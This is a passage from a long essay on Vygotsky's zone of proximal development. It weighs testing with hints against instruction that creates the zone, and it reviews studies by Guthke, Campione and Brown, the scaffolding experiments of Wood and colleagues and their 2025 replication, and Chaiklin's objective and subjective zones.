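Reuven Feuerstein, who worked in Israel, took the opposite approach. In his mediated testing, the examiner acts much more like a teacher, drawing the child's attention to what matters in a problem, asking for reasons and changing the help as the child responds. The aim is to change how the child thinks and to observe that change. Poehner considers this closer to Vygotsky's own vision. Budoff objected that an observer can hardly separate what the tester contributed from what the student understands and can apply. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a score, because a talented examiner and a poor one could give the same child very different results, and nobody reading the report would know which kind of examiner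 had tested the child.

#### Counting hints

Scripted hints are a compromise between Budoff's separate lesson and Feuerstein's free conversation. Jürgen Guthke and colleagues in Leipzig built one of the clearest examples, a test of aptitude for languages. The test-taker sees rows of shapes, each with a caption in an invented language, and has to fill in a missing caption. In one problem the answer is "gadu ski la", where *gadu* is the triangle, *ski* is the square and *la* means they are side by side.

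After a wrong answer, the examiner only asks the examinee to think again. After a second, he tells the examinee to consider which rows are most relevant. Next he points to rows three and four, and then to the differences in the positions of the shapes and in the words. If that fails, he gives the answer and explains it. He uses the same five prompts for every problem in the test. In one variation, the examiner also asks for the rule behind each correct answer, to catch lucky guesses.

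The result is a score based on the number of prompts and the time taken, and a profile of the errors the person made and the kinds of help that worked. Teachers use the profile to plan lessons, and the examinee then takes a parallel version of the test. Guthke expected examinees to need fewer and vaguer hints by then, though not everyone would manage without them. He also thought that a person has many zones, one for each domain, so a teacher could learn little about someone's zone for fractions from a good result with invented captions.

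In the United States, Joseph Campione, Ann Brown and Roberta Ferrara developed the graduated prompts method. The examiner has a list of hints for each problem, prepared in advance and running from vague to explicit, and gives the next one whenever the child fails. The score is the number of hints the child needs. Campione and Brown (1985) presented the approach with some initial data in *Dynamic assessment*. They were interested in transfer as well as learning, so they also considered whether a child can apply a solution to new problems.

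Vygotsky gave help freely and recorded how far up the scale of problems the child got with it, whereas a graduated-prompt tester fixes the problem and counts the hints the child needs to solve it. This specifies the amount of help, which Vygotsky's definition doesn't. A hint that gives away the solution also doesn't spoil the test, because it comes last and a child who needs it gets the worst score. However, each hint counts as one, even though the step from "think again" to "look at rows three and four" may be much bigger than the step from there to the next hint.

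In 1983, N. R. Bryant, Brown and Campione gave preschool children matrix puzzles to test whether a score from a session of graduated hints predicted their gains between a pretest and a posttest better than an ordinary unaided score did. The unaided score correlated with the gains at 0.45 and the score with hints at 0.60. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in gains that each score accounts for, about 20% and 36%. The hints therefore added a good deal of information, though almost two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

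That is better evidence than anything in Vygotsky's lecture, if only because it includes numbers, but it supports a narrower claim than his, which was about a child's progress through several years of school. The children learned to solve matrices during the hints, and their gains were also measured on matrices, so we would expect those who learned more easily to gain more.

A later study, *Predictive validity of dynamic testing and working memory* (2011), followed 78 children for three years. Their average age was 11.6, and some had reading disabilities. They took reading tests and tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The memory tests were given in an initial condition without help, a "gain" condition with hints, and a "maintenance" condition that measured how well the child kept the improvement without hints. Preliminary results suggested that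 the maintenance condition was the one related to growth in reading. If that holds up, what a child retains after help ends may matter more than what the child can do with help, which would favour Budoff's retest over Vygotsky's aided score.

#### What the scores measure

Testers now claim less about what they measure. Sternberg and Grigorenko, whom Poehner cites, separate dynamic testing, which explores a person's potential to develop, from dynamic assessment, which tries to promote that development. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individuallizing Instructions*, argues that graduated prompts can in principle show teachers how a child learns during instruction, but warns that not all dynamic methods are suited to this. On that view, a hint count describes how readily a child learns a certain kind of task from a certain kind of instruction, which is useful to know but much less than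 a measure of the child's future mental development.

Some Vygotsky scholars doubt that testing with hints has anything to do with the zone. Chaiklin argues that Vygotsky meant the zone to show how near a child is to the next age period, a major reorganization of the whole mind, and that help is informative only when it involves the functions needed for that transition. On his reading, people who study help with particular school subjects should call it "assisted instruction" and not refer to the zone. Poehner replies that Vygotsky's methods can be used on problems beyond those he applied them to, and that Vygotsky's own colleagues extended them to adults with brain damage. They could both be right, since Chaiklin's account fits *The Problem of Age* well, and a procedure can be valuable without measuring what Vygotsky had in mind. A good correlation between hint counts and later learning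 therefore does not necessarily support Vygotsky's theory.

### Whether the ability was already there

The main objection to all the scripted methods is that they treat ability as something already inside the child. Budoff wanted to know how much of a performance came from the tester and how much from the student, as if the tester's part could be subtracted to leave the student's. Poehner contrasts this with a remark by Elkonin, one of the editors of the 1935 collection, that Vygotsky saw interaction as "a source of development" rather than an outside influence on "what is already there". If Elkonin is right, the subtraction makes no sense, because the ability is still forming through the interaction between tester and student.

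Testers can reasonably reply that they don't have to measure the examiner's contribution to a child's performance as long as they keep it constant. If every child gets the same hints in the same order and some need one while others need five, the hints can't explain the difference. These testers also don't think of ability as fixed. Budoff trained children because he believed that abilities can change.

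The weak part of this reply is its assumption that the same script gives everyone the same help. Orasanu rejects this assumption in *Constraints of Text and Setting on Measurement of Mental Ability*, a paper for a 1976 symposium. A standard procedure may suit one group of children and baffle another, so that the difference in their scores comes partly from the procedure. Orasanu's best example is a set of experiments by Cole and colleagues among the Kpelle people of Liberia. Participants learned separately that pressing buttons on differently coloured panels of a metal box produced a marble or a ball bearing, and that dropping the right one into a hole in a third panel produced a sweet. They then had to combine the two steps. Only 25% of the Kpelle did so straight away, but about 65% did with prodding and some trial and error.

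Cole's team then kept the procedure and changed the objects. The Kpelle now took a key from one of two matchboxes and used it to open a locked box, and 70 to 80% solved the problem at once. Mixing the two versions showed that the difficulty lay in the first step. When people had to start with the metal box, 10% solved the problem directly, compared with 80% when they started with the matchboxes. American six- and seven-year-olds produced the same results, although psychologists had earlier concluded from tests with the metal box that young children couldn't make this sort of inference.

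Orasanu uses this to argue that scores describe an encounter between a person, a tester and some materials, and that nobody has a pure measure of ability. But the experiments also fit the assessment reading. The matchboxes did not teach anyone to combine two steps, so the people who succeeded with them must already have had that ability, which the strange apparatus had hidden. Orasanu's own conclusion, that there was nothing wrong with the younger children's ability to integrate the steps, is the kind of statement that reading allows.

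A finding by Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl, two other developers of dynamic tests, supports it in the same way. They asked children to think aloud or to explain their choices while solving problems. Poehner reports that children who usually did badly on ordinary tests improved more from this than children who were already doing well. An instruction to think aloud contains no part of the solution, so the examiner did not supply the reasoning, even if talking gave the children a new way of thinking, as a critic could argue.

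So the answer may differ from one hint to the next. If an examinee in Leipzig gets the caption right after being asked to think again, it is hard to deny that she already had the ability. If she gets it right only after the examiner has directed her to the two rows that matter and told her what to compare, the examiner has done a good part of the analysis. Her success then shows that she could finish the analysis, but not whether she could have started it on her own.

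## The zone as something that teaching creates

An examinee who needs someone to point out the relevant rows of a puzzle may later learn to look for them without being prompted. On the instructional reading, she has then gained a way of thinking that began in her exchange with the examiner. Vygotsky argues for something like this in his 1934 paper, though he writes about teachers and pupils rather than testers. He reaches this view by rejecting three other accounts of how teaching relates to development.

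### Piaget, Thorndike and Koffka

Vygotsky thought the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget treated development as independent of teaching. Piaget would ask five-year-olds why the sun doesn't fall down. He chose a question they couldn't answer from knowledge because the answer they invented would show how they think without help from anything adults have taught them. Vygotsky saw the same assumption in schools that waited for a child's memory and attention to mature before starting arithmetic. If schools always wait, nobody can find out whether earlier teaching could have helped memory and attention mature.

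Vygotsky's evidence comes from special schools. Studies had found that mentally backward children (the term of the time) had little aptitude for abstract thought, so their teachers relied entirely on visual aids. Vygotsky says, without giving figures, that this made the children's weakness worse by getting them used to doing without abstraction. He also says that the method extinguished elements of abstract thinking "which every child has", which implies that abstract thinking had begun to develop before the schools neglected it. Teaching would then be necessary for abstract thinking to grow, but would not be its origin.

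Vygotsky isn't quite fair to Piaget. An interviewer can exclude school knowledge to isolate one influence without claiming that school changes nothing. Later in the same paper, he relies on Piaget's finding that moral judgement grows out of collaboration.

The American psychologists William James and Edward Thorndike held roughly the opposite view, that teaching and development are the same thing. James thought a person is a collection of habits, so each habit a pupil acquires is a bit of development. Thorndike supported this view with experiments in which adults who had practised judging short lines could not then judge long ones. He concluded that the mind has no general power of attention or memory for a school to strengthen, only many separate abilities. Vygotsky objects that this leaves no real difference between an adult learning to ride a bicycle and a child learning to write.

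Thorndike's theory is the most awkward of the three for Vygotsky. If practice with short lines does not carry over to long ones, it is hard to see how writing lessons could change a child's thinking in general. Vygotsky accepts the experiments but replies that school subjects differ in how much they contribute to general development, and that their contributions change with age. He leaves later researchers to find out how much each subject contributes.

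Kurt Koffka, a German Gestalt psychologist, combined the other two views. He thought development consisted of both the growth of the nervous system and learning, and that each helped the other. A child who learns one operation also grasps a principle that applies to many more, so one step in learning brings two steps in development. Vygotsky complains that Koffka hardly explains how growth and learning affect each other.

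Even so, Vygotsky's own position looks like an expanded version of Koffka's. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky says that one step in learning can mean a hundred steps in development, and he calls this the most positive feature of "this new theory". Zaretsky emphasizes this remark and takes the new theory to be Vygotsky's. But the remark closely echoes Koffka's two steps, so Vygotsky may have been praising Koffka.

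### First between people, then within the child

Vygotsky's alternative starts from his claim that every higher function appears twice, first between people and then within the child. He calls this the basic law of development and applies it to reflection as well as to speech. A child first has to give reasons because someone else asks for them in an argument, and only later reflects by asking himself for them. Vygotsky says much the same of the will, since children can follow a rule in a group before they can deliberately hold themselves to one.

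Vygotsky argues that higher functions start between people, and that teaching takes place between people. Good teaching therefore sets off processes that at first depend on the teacher and later become the pupil's own, and that without teaching "would not arise at all". This is what he means by calling the creation of the zone the essential characteristic of teaching. On the 1934 account, a child's success with help is an early stage of the function itself, whereas a tester treats it as a sign of something growing inside the child.

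Each step of this argument can be disputed, starting with the order of events. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, describes a study in which Hodapp, Goldfield and Boyatzis watched 17 mothers play turn-taking games with their babies every month from age 8 to 16 months. The babies could find their hidden mother during peekaboo at least a month before they showed the same skill in less interactive settings, such as Piaget's test of whether a baby will search for a hidden object. The law predicts this order. But the mothers also made noises while they hid, to hold the baby's attention. A skill that was developing by itself would also appear first where conditions were easiest, so the order doesn't show whether the games caused it.

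The claim that higher functions would not arise without teaching is harder to defend. Vygotsky gives the example of a child with deaf parents who never hears speech, and therefore stays mute and does not develop the functions that depend on speech. But children whose deaf parents sign to them acquire a full language. And when Nicaragua brought large numbers of deaf children together in schools in the late 1970s, the children developed a new sign language among themselves. They needed one another, which fits the law of two appearances, but they did not need teaching in any ordinary sense.

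Ivich (2024), in *Lev S. Vygotsky (1896–1934)*, defends a more careful version. He accepts that heredity largely determines a child's capacity for language, but argues that the adults around the child, besides triggering that capacity, supply an actual language. The child first uses this language to communicate and then turns it into a tool for thinking. On this account, thinking in words is a new function, formed when language and thought combine.

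Peg Griffin and Michael Cole, in their chapter of Rogoff and Wertsch (1984), admit that it is hard to tell triggering a function from helping to build it if an adult simply helps a child through a fixed series of next steps. A child who was maturing anyway and needed only a nudge at each stage would look much the same.

The last step, from social life in general to school, is the weakest. Even if every higher function begins between people, it doesn't follow that these functions begin in lessons, or that every lesson begins one. Vygotsky says only that he has "no hesitation" in applying the law to teaching. At one point he calls every process of teaching a source of development, but his own remarks about typing contradict this. He needs the narrower claim he makes a few lines earlier, about teaching "organized on the right basis". Chaiklin denies that interaction creates functions at all.

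### Why learning to write is different from learning to type

Vygotsky thought typing lessons only add a skill to functions an adult already has. A child learning to write, by contrast, has to do deliberately what he has always done in speech without noticing. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky explains that the child must break a word into sounds, choose a letter for each, and make himself clear to a reader who isn't there to ask what he means. This deliberate control is still forming at school age. In the 1934 paper, Vygotsky says that arithmetic and natural science, like writing, center on the new mental formations of that age.

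A gap between unaided and aided performance is therefore not enough to make a zone. A beginner at the typewriter also does better with a coach, and an examiner could measure the difference, but on Vygotsky's account the coaching does not develop anything. Teaching creates a zone only if it calls on functions that have not finished forming, so the same subject can be taught in a way that creates one or in a way that doesn't. A teacher could tell the nine-year-old with the handshake problem to multiply the number of people by one less than that number and halve the result, which for four people gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. The child would then get every such problem right but might be no closer to counting in an orderly way.

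A teacher can't easily tell beforehand which lessons will have wider effects. Vygotsky says special studies have shown how learning to write sets off new cycles of development, and promises to discuss them, but the paper ends without describing any.

Luria expected literacy to lead people in Uzbekistan to remember things by using associations and other aids instead of relying on direct recall, but later evidence gives this little support. Cole reports in Wertsch that recall improved markedly only among people with a fairly high level of education, and that some people in every group already used such aids. In another large study, people drew pictures to help them remember words, and the results were too disorderly to support any conclusion.

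Sylvia Scribner and Cole later studied the Vai people of Liberia, who have their own script and usually learn it outside school. Vai adults who were literate in the script did better on tasks that resembled their uses of it, such as explaining something clearly to a person who wasn't present, but they had no general advantage in memory or reasoning. Vygotsky could answer that adults were past the age at which learning to write would have changed them. Still, the research separated the effects of writing from those of schooling, which ordinary classroom studies can't do, and the result seems to fit Thorndike's view of the mind as a collection of separate abilities better than the idea that learning to write transforms the mind.

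The other half of the contrast is also uncertain, because a tool that somebody takes up late in life may change their thinking. Ivich points out that people who get used to pocket calculators start doing simple arithmetic differently.

### Scaffolding and the block pyramid

Most teachers know the instructional reading of the zone through scaffolding, which was not originally part of Vygotsky's theory. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, recalls hearing about scaffolding around 1975 as a doctoral student in Jerome Bruner's laboratory at Oxford. The group was studying how babies pick up meaning from repetitive games such as peekaboo, and read Vygotsky alongside philosophers of language. The word first appeared in a 1976 article by David Wood, Bruner and Gail Ross, which did not mention Vygotsky.

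Wood, Bruner and Ross observed a tutor working with 30 children aged three, four and five. Each child had to fit 21 wooden blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor let the child do as much as possible alone, gave spoken hints first and helped physically only when those failed. Student notes on Coggle, a diagram-sharing site, give the results by age.

| Age | Share of constructions made without help | Success after the tutor showed the child | Success after the tutor told the child |
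|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | Over 75% | 80% | 57% |

The three-year-olds usually rejected the tutor's suggestions, especially spoken ones, while the older children almost never did. A good tutor therefore had to do different things for children of different ages. Wood, Bruner and Ross listed six things a tutor does: getting the child interested, simplifying the task, keeping the child working towards the goal, pointing out what matters, controlling frustration and demonstrating solutions. They thought that children have to be able to recognize a solution before they can produce one. On their account, the tutor temporarily takes over the parts of the task that are beyond the child, and the child's understanding of how to do the task develops.

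This study shows how one tutor's help varied with the children's age. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the children learned more than they would have with another kind of help or none.

#### A famous experiment and its replication

Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tried to answer part of that question in 1978. They divided 32 three-year-olds into four groups of eight, gave them a similar block puzzle, and defined five levels of help, from the vaguest to the most explicit. In the "contingent" group, the tutor moved to the next more explicit level after a failure and the next less explicit level after a success. One of the other groups got only demonstrations, another got only spoken instruction, and the third got help that alternated automatically between the most and least explicit levels. Afterwards the children worked alone, and the contingent group did much better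 than the rest. Stone calls the results ambiguous because nobody had tested the children alone beforehand.

The differences were also suspiciously large. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* gives effect sizes between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations, when even one would be remarkable for a teaching method.

In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, whom they randomly assigned to the four methods. Their tutors followed the instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the original tutors. This time, children who had received contingent help did no better alone than the others.

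Hendrick notes that the results for the other three methods closely matched those of 1978. Only the original contingent group stands out, and its eight children attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. Perhaps they happened to be keener, which random assignment can't prevent in such a small group.

The researchers interpret the failure differently. Nienke Smit, who led the replication, told Hendrick that many three-year-olds had trouble paying attention to the task and the tutor. Wood wrote to Smit that small children's environment has changed a lot, though he thought preschoolers should still be able to learn the puzzle. Hendrick rightly worries that this explanation could protect the theory from any bad result, since Wood doesn't say what has changed. Hendrick himself blames the rule, which doesn't specify what counts as a failure or how long to let a child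 struggle. Smit adds in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that the study does not show that scaffolding never works.

There is some evidence on the other side. Stone describes an experiment by Pacifici and Bearison (1991) in which 29 three-year-olds did a set of puzzles before and after a session with an adult. Twenty of them worked with an experimenter who adjusted the help according to a rule, and nine worked with their mothers, who helped as they saw fit. Both groups improved, and the experimenter's group improved more. But a trained experimenter differs from a mother in many ways besides how well she adjusts her hints, and nine children is again very few, so the replication is much stronger evidence about the rule.

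The failed replication matters less to the instructional reading than it might seem, because every child in both versions of the block experiment had a teacher. In the replication, one way of adjusting help was no better than three cruder ways of teaching, but the experiment did not test whether any of the children would have learned to build the pyramid without teaching.

### Finishing a task and developing a function

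A more basic criticism is that scaffolding explains how a child completes a task, not how the child develops. Griffin and Cole point out that builders can only put up more or less scaffolding, whereas adults give different kinds of help, such as directing a child's attention or remembering a piece of information for them. They also object that the metaphor assumes the adult has already set the goal, so it can't account for a child who discovers a new one. The Finnish researcher Yrjö Engeström, whom Stone quotes, likewise says that scaffolding "is restricted to the acquisition of the given".

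Xi and Lantolf (2020) conclude in *Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development* that the two ideas are at best partly similar, and that equating them may weaken Vygotsky's theory.

Stone defends scaffolding, though he agrees that it needs work. He says Wood, Bruner and Ross never cared only about the finished pyramid. A builder needs the same scaffolding for each new house, but a child should need less help each time because their understanding has changed. Bruner made a stronger claim in a 1985 passage that OER Africa reprints, in which the tutor supports the child until they gain conscious control of "a new function or conceptual system". So he, at least, thought scaffolding applied to functions.

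Stone tries to explain how the child's understanding changes. Adults often say things that a child can't fully understand yet, and the child has to work out what they meant from what happens next. In one of his examples, a mother offers her child a toy telephone and asks, "Do you want to talk to Daddy?" The child doesn't understand, so the mother acts out a telephone call bit by bit, encouraging the child to join in after each part. From this, the child infers what the question meant rather than simply copying the mother.

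This is a good account of how help can lead to understanding without giving the answer away. It doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a child could learn what a question means, or how a puzzle works, using powers of inference they already had. Stone concedes that he has no model of how such inferences work.

Reciprocal teaching, a method that Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed for children who struggled with reading comprehension, is better evidence for the defence. Teacher and pupils take turns summarizing a passage, asking questions about it, clearing up difficulties and predicting what comes next. The teacher does most of this at first and gradually hands it over to the pupils. The method applies the law of two appearances, since the questions that people first ask one another become questions that a reader asks alone. Stone reports gains on standardized reading tests two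 or more months later, which suggests that the benefits extended beyond the lessons, though Palincsar and Brown thought that the particular strategies and the 20 days of practice also contributed.

### Joint activity, developmental teaching and performance

Other psychologists who hold the instructional reading disagree with scaffolding, and with one another, about what teaching creates.

Denis Newman, Griffin and Cole thought that people create the task itself together. They gave about a dozen small groups of nine- and ten-year-olds four chemicals and asked them to mix all six possible pairs without repeating any. The teacher deliberately left the children alone, and at first they joked about Frankenstein and mixed whatever they could get hold of. In many groups the children then argued over whether somebody could have another turn, which they could settle only by working out whether any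 pairs were left. Some went on to find an orderly way of listing the pairs, while others did so only when the teacher came back and asked how they knew they had finished.

In an ordinary test the examiner states the problem, so nobody learns whether a child could have discovered it. Here the problem arose from a quarrel about fairness, and neither the teacher nor any one child had planned this. But the researchers could not tell whether the children who listed the pairs in order had just learned to think this way or already could and finally had a reason to.

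Another of Griffin and Cole's examples fits the assessment reading better. Luis Moll and Stephen Diaz studied Spanish-speaking children whose teachers had them sounding out single words in English, while the same children were writing book reports in Spanish. When Moll and Diaz gave the children a fourth-grade English text and let them discuss it in either language, they understood it. The teachers' insistence on correct pronunciation had hidden an ability the children already had.

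The Soviet psychologist Vasily Davydov, who worked with Elkonin, thought that the zone is created mostly through the design of the curriculum. He wanted schools to produce theoretical thinking, meaning the ability to start from a general relationship and work out particular cases from it. Children in his mathematics programme compared lengths, weights and volumes, and recorded the results with letters, as in A > B, before they did any arithmetic. They then learned numbers as a way to express how many times one quantity fits into another. Davydov did not expect children to invent this way of thinking, even with an adult's help, because it took people centuries to work out. The curriculum has to lead them through it, though each child must carry out the steps.

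Mariane Hedegaard, a Danish psychologist, used the same principle in a teaching experiment that followed a class from third to fifth grade as it studied the evolution of animals, the origin of humans and changes in human societies. She planned for the class as a whole and tried to connect the general relationships in each subject with the children's own questions. In her version, pupils have more say in how they reach the goal of the lessons, but the teacher still knows what that goal is.

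A well-designed curriculum does not work by itself. Griffin and Cole, drawing on Davydov and Markova, warn that nobody can guarantee that a child will enter fully into an activity. They describe two boys who had half an hour to prepare for a documentary about their summer camp and spent the first ten minutes refusing. Then the boys suddenly took over, asked the adult for help with spelling and notes, and read their script far more fluently than usual. The adult had been offering much the same help before, but it became useful only when the boys decided to use it.

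The American psychologist Lois Holzman takes this view furthest. She and Fred Newman (not the Newman of the chemicals study) argue that the zone is an activity, rather than a distance or a place, in which people do together what they don't yet know how to do. When a baby babbles, adults answer as though it had spoken, so the baby takes part in conversations before it can talk. For Holzman and Newman, everyone involved creates the zone, and creating it is itself development rather than a means to a later result. Holzman has applied this in theatre and youth programmes. The idea captures something that tests of single children miss. But they specify no function that should appear afterwards, so it is hard to say what result would count against the idea.

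### What an experiment would have to show

Day and Cordon (1993) ran an experiment that comes closer than the block pyramid to testing whether instruction changes how children reason. As Stone reports it, they taught 64 third-graders to solve problems with a balance scale. A child has to predict which side will go down when the two sides hold different weights at different distances from the middle. Young children tend to look only at the weights, so to master the task they must learn to consider weight and distance together. For 32 of the children, the experimenter adjusted the help according to what the child had just done. The other 32 received instruction that was not adjusted in this way.

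The children with adjusted help learned faster and retained more of what they learned. This remained true after Day and Cordon allowed for differences in impulsivity, independence and verbal intelligence. These characteristics also seemed to matter more for the children without adjusted help, so the adjustment may have compensated for some of the children's weaknesses.

The experiment does not rule out that the function was already there. Both groups received teaching, so the experiment compared two methods and had no untaught group for comparison. An eight-year-old who was nearly ready to consider weight and distance together would probably learn faster from well-timed hints, whether the hints built this ability or only brought it out.

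A better experiment would begin with children who fail the problems even with generous help, and so have no measurable zone for them. Researchers would then teach only some of the children. Later, both groups would try new problems with the same help as before. If only the taught children could now use that help, teaching would have created a zone where the first test had found none.

A defender of the assessment reading could still say that the teaching had triggered something latent. The best answer would be evidence that different kinds of teaching lead to different ways of thinking, since a trigger can release only what is already there. But Thorndike would also expect results to vary with the lesson, because he thought that pupils learn exactly the habits they practise. Ruling out his explanation as well would require the children to use the new way of thinking on problems quite unlike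 the ones they had studied.

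## Whether the two readings conflict

In his 1934 paper, Vygotsky defines the zone as a gap between two levels and also says that teaching creates it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a gap that exists before teaching begins cannot be wholly the product of that teaching.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. A child's aided level is what the child would do with help, and this can be true before anyone helps, just as sugar is soluble before it is put in water. The girl with the handshake problem may already be able to solve it with a hint before anyone gives her one. In that case, the hint leads her to the answer, but the gap between her two levels was already there.

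Vygotsky says both that help reveals the zone and that teaching creates it. These statements contradict each other only if they refer to the same zone, if the teaching that creates the zone is also the help that reveals it, and if "creates" means "creates entirely". Anyone who wants to keep both statements has to give up one of these assumptions.

### One zone with two uses

Vygotsky seems to have planned to discuss the zone twice. In *The Problem of Age* he discusses its value for diagnosis and promises a later chapter on its value for education, which, as Zaretsky notes, he never wrote. On this plan, an examiner and a teacher use the same zone, the examiner to find out which functions are maturing and the teacher to decide what to work on.

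Some of Vygotsky's wording suggests that teaching develops what is already in the learner, as a gardener waters buds but does not create them. He says that teaching "awakens and puts in motion" processes of development, and whatever a teacher awakens must already have been there. But in the same passage he says that these processes would not arise without teaching, and treating the two readings as two uses of one concept can't explain that.

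### Past teaching and present testing

The contradiction also disappears if the teaching that creates a zone comes before the test that finds it. Suppose the girl's class spent last month working out how many matches a football league needs if every team plays every other team once. Those lessons may be why she can use the hint about handshakes in today's test.

The 1934 paper supports this fairly well. Vygotsky insists that education starts long before school, and that a child who begins arithmetic has already dealt with quantities and done some adding and subtracting, so an examiner never meets an untaught child. He also says that development follows learning, "creating zones of proximate development" (Mitchell's word for "proximal"). This suggests that a pupil picks up an operation from a teacher before the thinking behind it becomes the pupil's own.

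Valsiner and van der Veer reject this order in time. They take Vygotsky's claim that teaching runs ahead of development to mean that teaching works on functions that are still forming. If they are right, the zone can be created and revealed in the same session, and the division between earlier lessons and a later test doesn't hold. It certainly doesn't hold for an examiner like Feuerstein, who teaches during the test.

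Teaching can raise what a child does alone as well as what the child does with help. If lessons take a child from a mental age of seven to eight alone, and from nine to nine and a half with help, the gap shrinks from two years to a year and a half, although the child has advanced on both counts. The lessons have created a new range of problems that the child can solve with help, but the width of the gap doesn't show it. This may be how Vygotsky could say both that teaching creates the zone and that children from homes with books had used up much of theirs.

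Zaretsky gives the zone two boundaries. The child can solve problems alone up to the inner boundary and can understand help up to the outer one. Teaching can move both, so a child's zone may span two years at age seven and again at age nine but contain entirely different problems.

However, past teaching can't be the only source of the zone, because a child who benefits from a first lesson must have brought something to it that no lesson had supplied. Anyone who resolves the contradiction this way therefore has to read "creates" as "helps to create", which is a more believable claim.

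### Two ideas under one name

Perhaps Vygotsky used one name for two ideas: a number that a tester gets by subtraction and an account of how new functions form. That would explain the clash van der Veer sees between the concept's origin in intelligence testing and Vygotsky's other writings.

Valsiner and van der Veer distinguish three ways in which Vygotsky explained the zone. The first is a difference between two scores. The second is a general contrast, without numbers, between what a child can do with others and alone. In the third, from the lecture on play, there may be no helper, because a child who is pretending behaves as if "a head above himself", which can't be scored by subtracting one mental age from another.

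Yet they think Vygotsky was making one point to different audiences rather than using three concepts. The point was that functions are always forming behind the finished performances a tester sees. In 1931, before he used the term, he had compared mental testing with medicine, where a doctor uses symptoms to work out the underlying disease. With this view of testing, he would probably have regarded the gap in years as a symptom, and the maturing functions as what the examiner was trying to identify. His definition would then be at fault for equating the zone with the gap.

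### Chaiklin's objective and subjective zones

Seth Chaiklin argues in a 2003 chapter that Vygotsky had a single concept of the zone and that most people who use it have misunderstood it. He rejects three assumptions.

Chaiklin disputes three common assumptions about the zone. The first is that it applies to learning anything, so that there is one zone for fractions and another for tennis. Chaiklin replies that Vygotsky was writing about development, specifically how a child passes from one age period to the next. The second is that the essential thing is help from someone more competent. But teachers have always helped their pupils, and for Chaiklin the help matters only because of its relation to functions that are maturing. The third is that the zone is a potential inside the learner, and that learning becomes quick and easy once a teacher has found it. Chaiklin thinks "potential" should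 mean only that certain functions have begun to mature, so that teaching has something to act on.

In Vygotsky's scheme of age periods, as Valsiner and van der Veer describe it, calm stretches of childhood alternate with crises, when a child's mental functions reorganize. The crises come at birth and at about one, three, seven, thirteen and seventeen. In each period some functions are central and others marginal. Speech, for example, is marginal in infancy, central in early childhood and marginal again later.

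Chaiklin's *objective zone* is the set of functions that children of a certain age must form to reach the next period. It belongs to a whole age group in a particular society, and testing a child does not reveal it. A society without schools presumably makes different demands on its seven-year-olds, so their objective zone is different. The *subjective zone* describes which of the necessary functions have started to mature in one child and how far they have developed. An aided test is a way to find this out. Chaiklin therefore holds that interaction with an adult identifies the maturing functions and does not create them.

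This interpretation removes the contradiction. It is consistent with the assessment reading on when the zone exists, but it does not treat the zone as a general capacity for learning. It also explains why Vygotsky cared so little about exactly how the examiner helped. If help only serves to show which functions are maturing, many kinds of help might work.

The people Chaiklin criticizes have a good answer. They can point out that he has to treat the 1934 claim about teaching as loose wording. They can also argue that, by Vygotsky's law of two appearances, the maturing functions began in earlier exchanges between the child and other people. So even if today's examiner only identifies these functions, interaction created them, and Chaiklin's claim holds for the test but not for the child's whole history.

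His concept of an objective zone helps his opponents' argument. If schools are the reason a society expects seven-year-olds to think in a certain way, then teaching as an institution has created the zone for that age group, even though no single lesson did.

Chaiklin is also too strict about school subjects. Vygotsky thought that each subject contributes to development in its own way, so researchers can study help with arithmetic as work in the zone if they can say which mental function the arithmetic is developing. Chaiklin can fairly complain that few researchers identify that function.

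### Whether a test can see the future

All these accounts assume that an aided test can reveal something about functions that are still forming. Valsiner and van der Veer doubt this. They point out that a child's functions finish developing at different times, and that an examiner can observe only the finished ones at any given moment. The aided test leads an unfinished function towards its final form, so the examiner sees a later state, reached with help, and has to guess what was there before. They call this a methodological paradox, because the zone refers to processes that are hidden in the present and become visible only later.

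This objection is too broad, because it would also rule out using a barometer to forecast rain, which nobody can observe in advance either. A barometer is useful because people have compared many readings with the weather that followed. Similar comparisons could justify trusting Vygotsky's aided test, but the real problem is that he had no such record.

Valsiner describes a version of the problem that is harder to solve, in a 1985 chapter that the two quote. Suppose a child learns to read with her grandmother's help. This proves that reading was within her zone, at least with that teacher and that method. But nobody can find out whether she could also have learned from her father, or from a schoolteacher who used another method, because she has already learned to read. So nobody can establish the full extent of her zone.

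Researchers could assign similar children to different teachers, which would show what usually works but would not settle the matter for any one child. Valsiner also uses "zone" more broadly than Vygotsky did, to include everything a child might do next with any helper. Van der Veer, Miedema and Wardekker, in *Vrijheid in gebondenheid*, say that Valsiner and his critics both depart from Vygotsky's original view of the zone. The objection does not apply to an examiner who claims only to know what a child did with a particular list of hints, but that is a much smaller claim.

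#### The four-year-old whose aided level keeps moving

Van der Veer and Valsiner's 1991 book on Vygotsky uses the example of a four-year-old girl to raise a related difficulty, which Poehner and Lantolf retell. Her mental age is four and a half when she works alone and seven when she has hints, so her zone is two and a half years. If what she does with help today is what she will do alone later, she should reach the level of seven unaided in two and a half years. But people will go on helping her in the meantime, so by the time she is five her aided level may be well above seven, which would make the forecast made at four out of date.

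This shows that her aided level at four is not a ceiling, and that when she can solve the seven-year-old's problems by herself depends on what happens to her in between. It doesn't refute the prediction that she will one day do so. Valsiner and van der Veer quote a Belgrade psychologist, Ignjatovic-Savic, who concluded that a session with a skilled examiner is a poor guide to the future of a child whose everyday companions are unlike the examiner, and that a tester should therefore look at a representative sample of the people the child learns from.

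Vygotsky can't treat the size of the zone both as the time a child will take to close it and as a sign of how fast the child will progress. He described two children with a mental age of eight, one of whom reaches twelve with help and the other nine. If the size of the zone is the time it takes to close, the first child will reach twelve without help in four years and the second will reach nine in one. Both then advance by one year of mental age per year, so the difference in their zones doesn't affect their speed. But Vygotsky claimed that the size of the zone governs how fast children progress at school, and this is the claim for which he offered evidence.

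#### Whether anything new appears

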